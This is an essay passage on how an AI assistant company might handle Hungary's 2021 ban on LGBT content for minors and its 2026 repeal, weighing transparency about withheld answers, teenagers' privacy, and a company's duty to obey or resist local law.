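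The harder case is a law that requires the company to withhold something. Hungary's 2021 ban would have been such a law if it covered chatbots. A company could then have withheld only what the law required, and only in Hungary. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to telling users, in each response, what type of information it has removed for legal reasons and why. It also rules out changing the substance or balance of facts to suit a country. So a teenager might get an incomplete answer but shouldn't be told something false, such as that homosexuality is an illness.

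Telling teenagers what the assistant has removed carries some risk for them. A note that it has removed information about homosexuality would show anyone who picked up the phone what the teenager had asked. The company could make the note more general for minors and let them delete the conversation, but a more general note would tell them less about what to look for elsewhere.

In April 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary's ban broke EU law. Sieps' *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) explains that the court found for the first time that a member state could breach the EU's founding values as well as its legislation. The court limited this finding to structural rules that cause serious and systemic violations of rights, so a company can't assume that every harsh age limit would fail the same way.

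On October 13, 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The amended law instead protects under-18s from material that can "seriously impair" their development. A cautious company could still read that as covering a question about being gay, so the table entry should give the new duty and the lawyers' reading of it as well as the age of 18. The change may also have had motives unrelated to children. Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law* (2026) notes that it could help release EU funding.

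A child who was 13 when the ban passed turned 18 in the year parliament removed it. A company that complies while it waits for the courts may therefore comply for someone's entire adolescence. It could instead challenge the law, withdraw the affected function or the whole assistant from the country, or disobey. Withdrawal avoids taking part in the restriction but also deprives users of a math tutor and a source of health information. Disobedience could expose local employees to prosecution.

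It is also worrying for a foreign company to decide for itself which laws to obey. Courts can refuse to apply a foreign law that violates their own country's fundamental principles, but they are public bodies that have to give reasons, and their decisions can be appealed. A company has no such authority. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a more modest standard for companies, which is to obey local law and, where it conflicts with internationally recognized rights, look for ways to honor those rights anyway. When a teenager asks about sexual orientation, that standard favors restricting the answer as little as the law allows. If a law instead required the company to report gay teenagers to the police, compliance would be unacceptable however narrowly the company read the law, and it should leave the country rather than report anyone.
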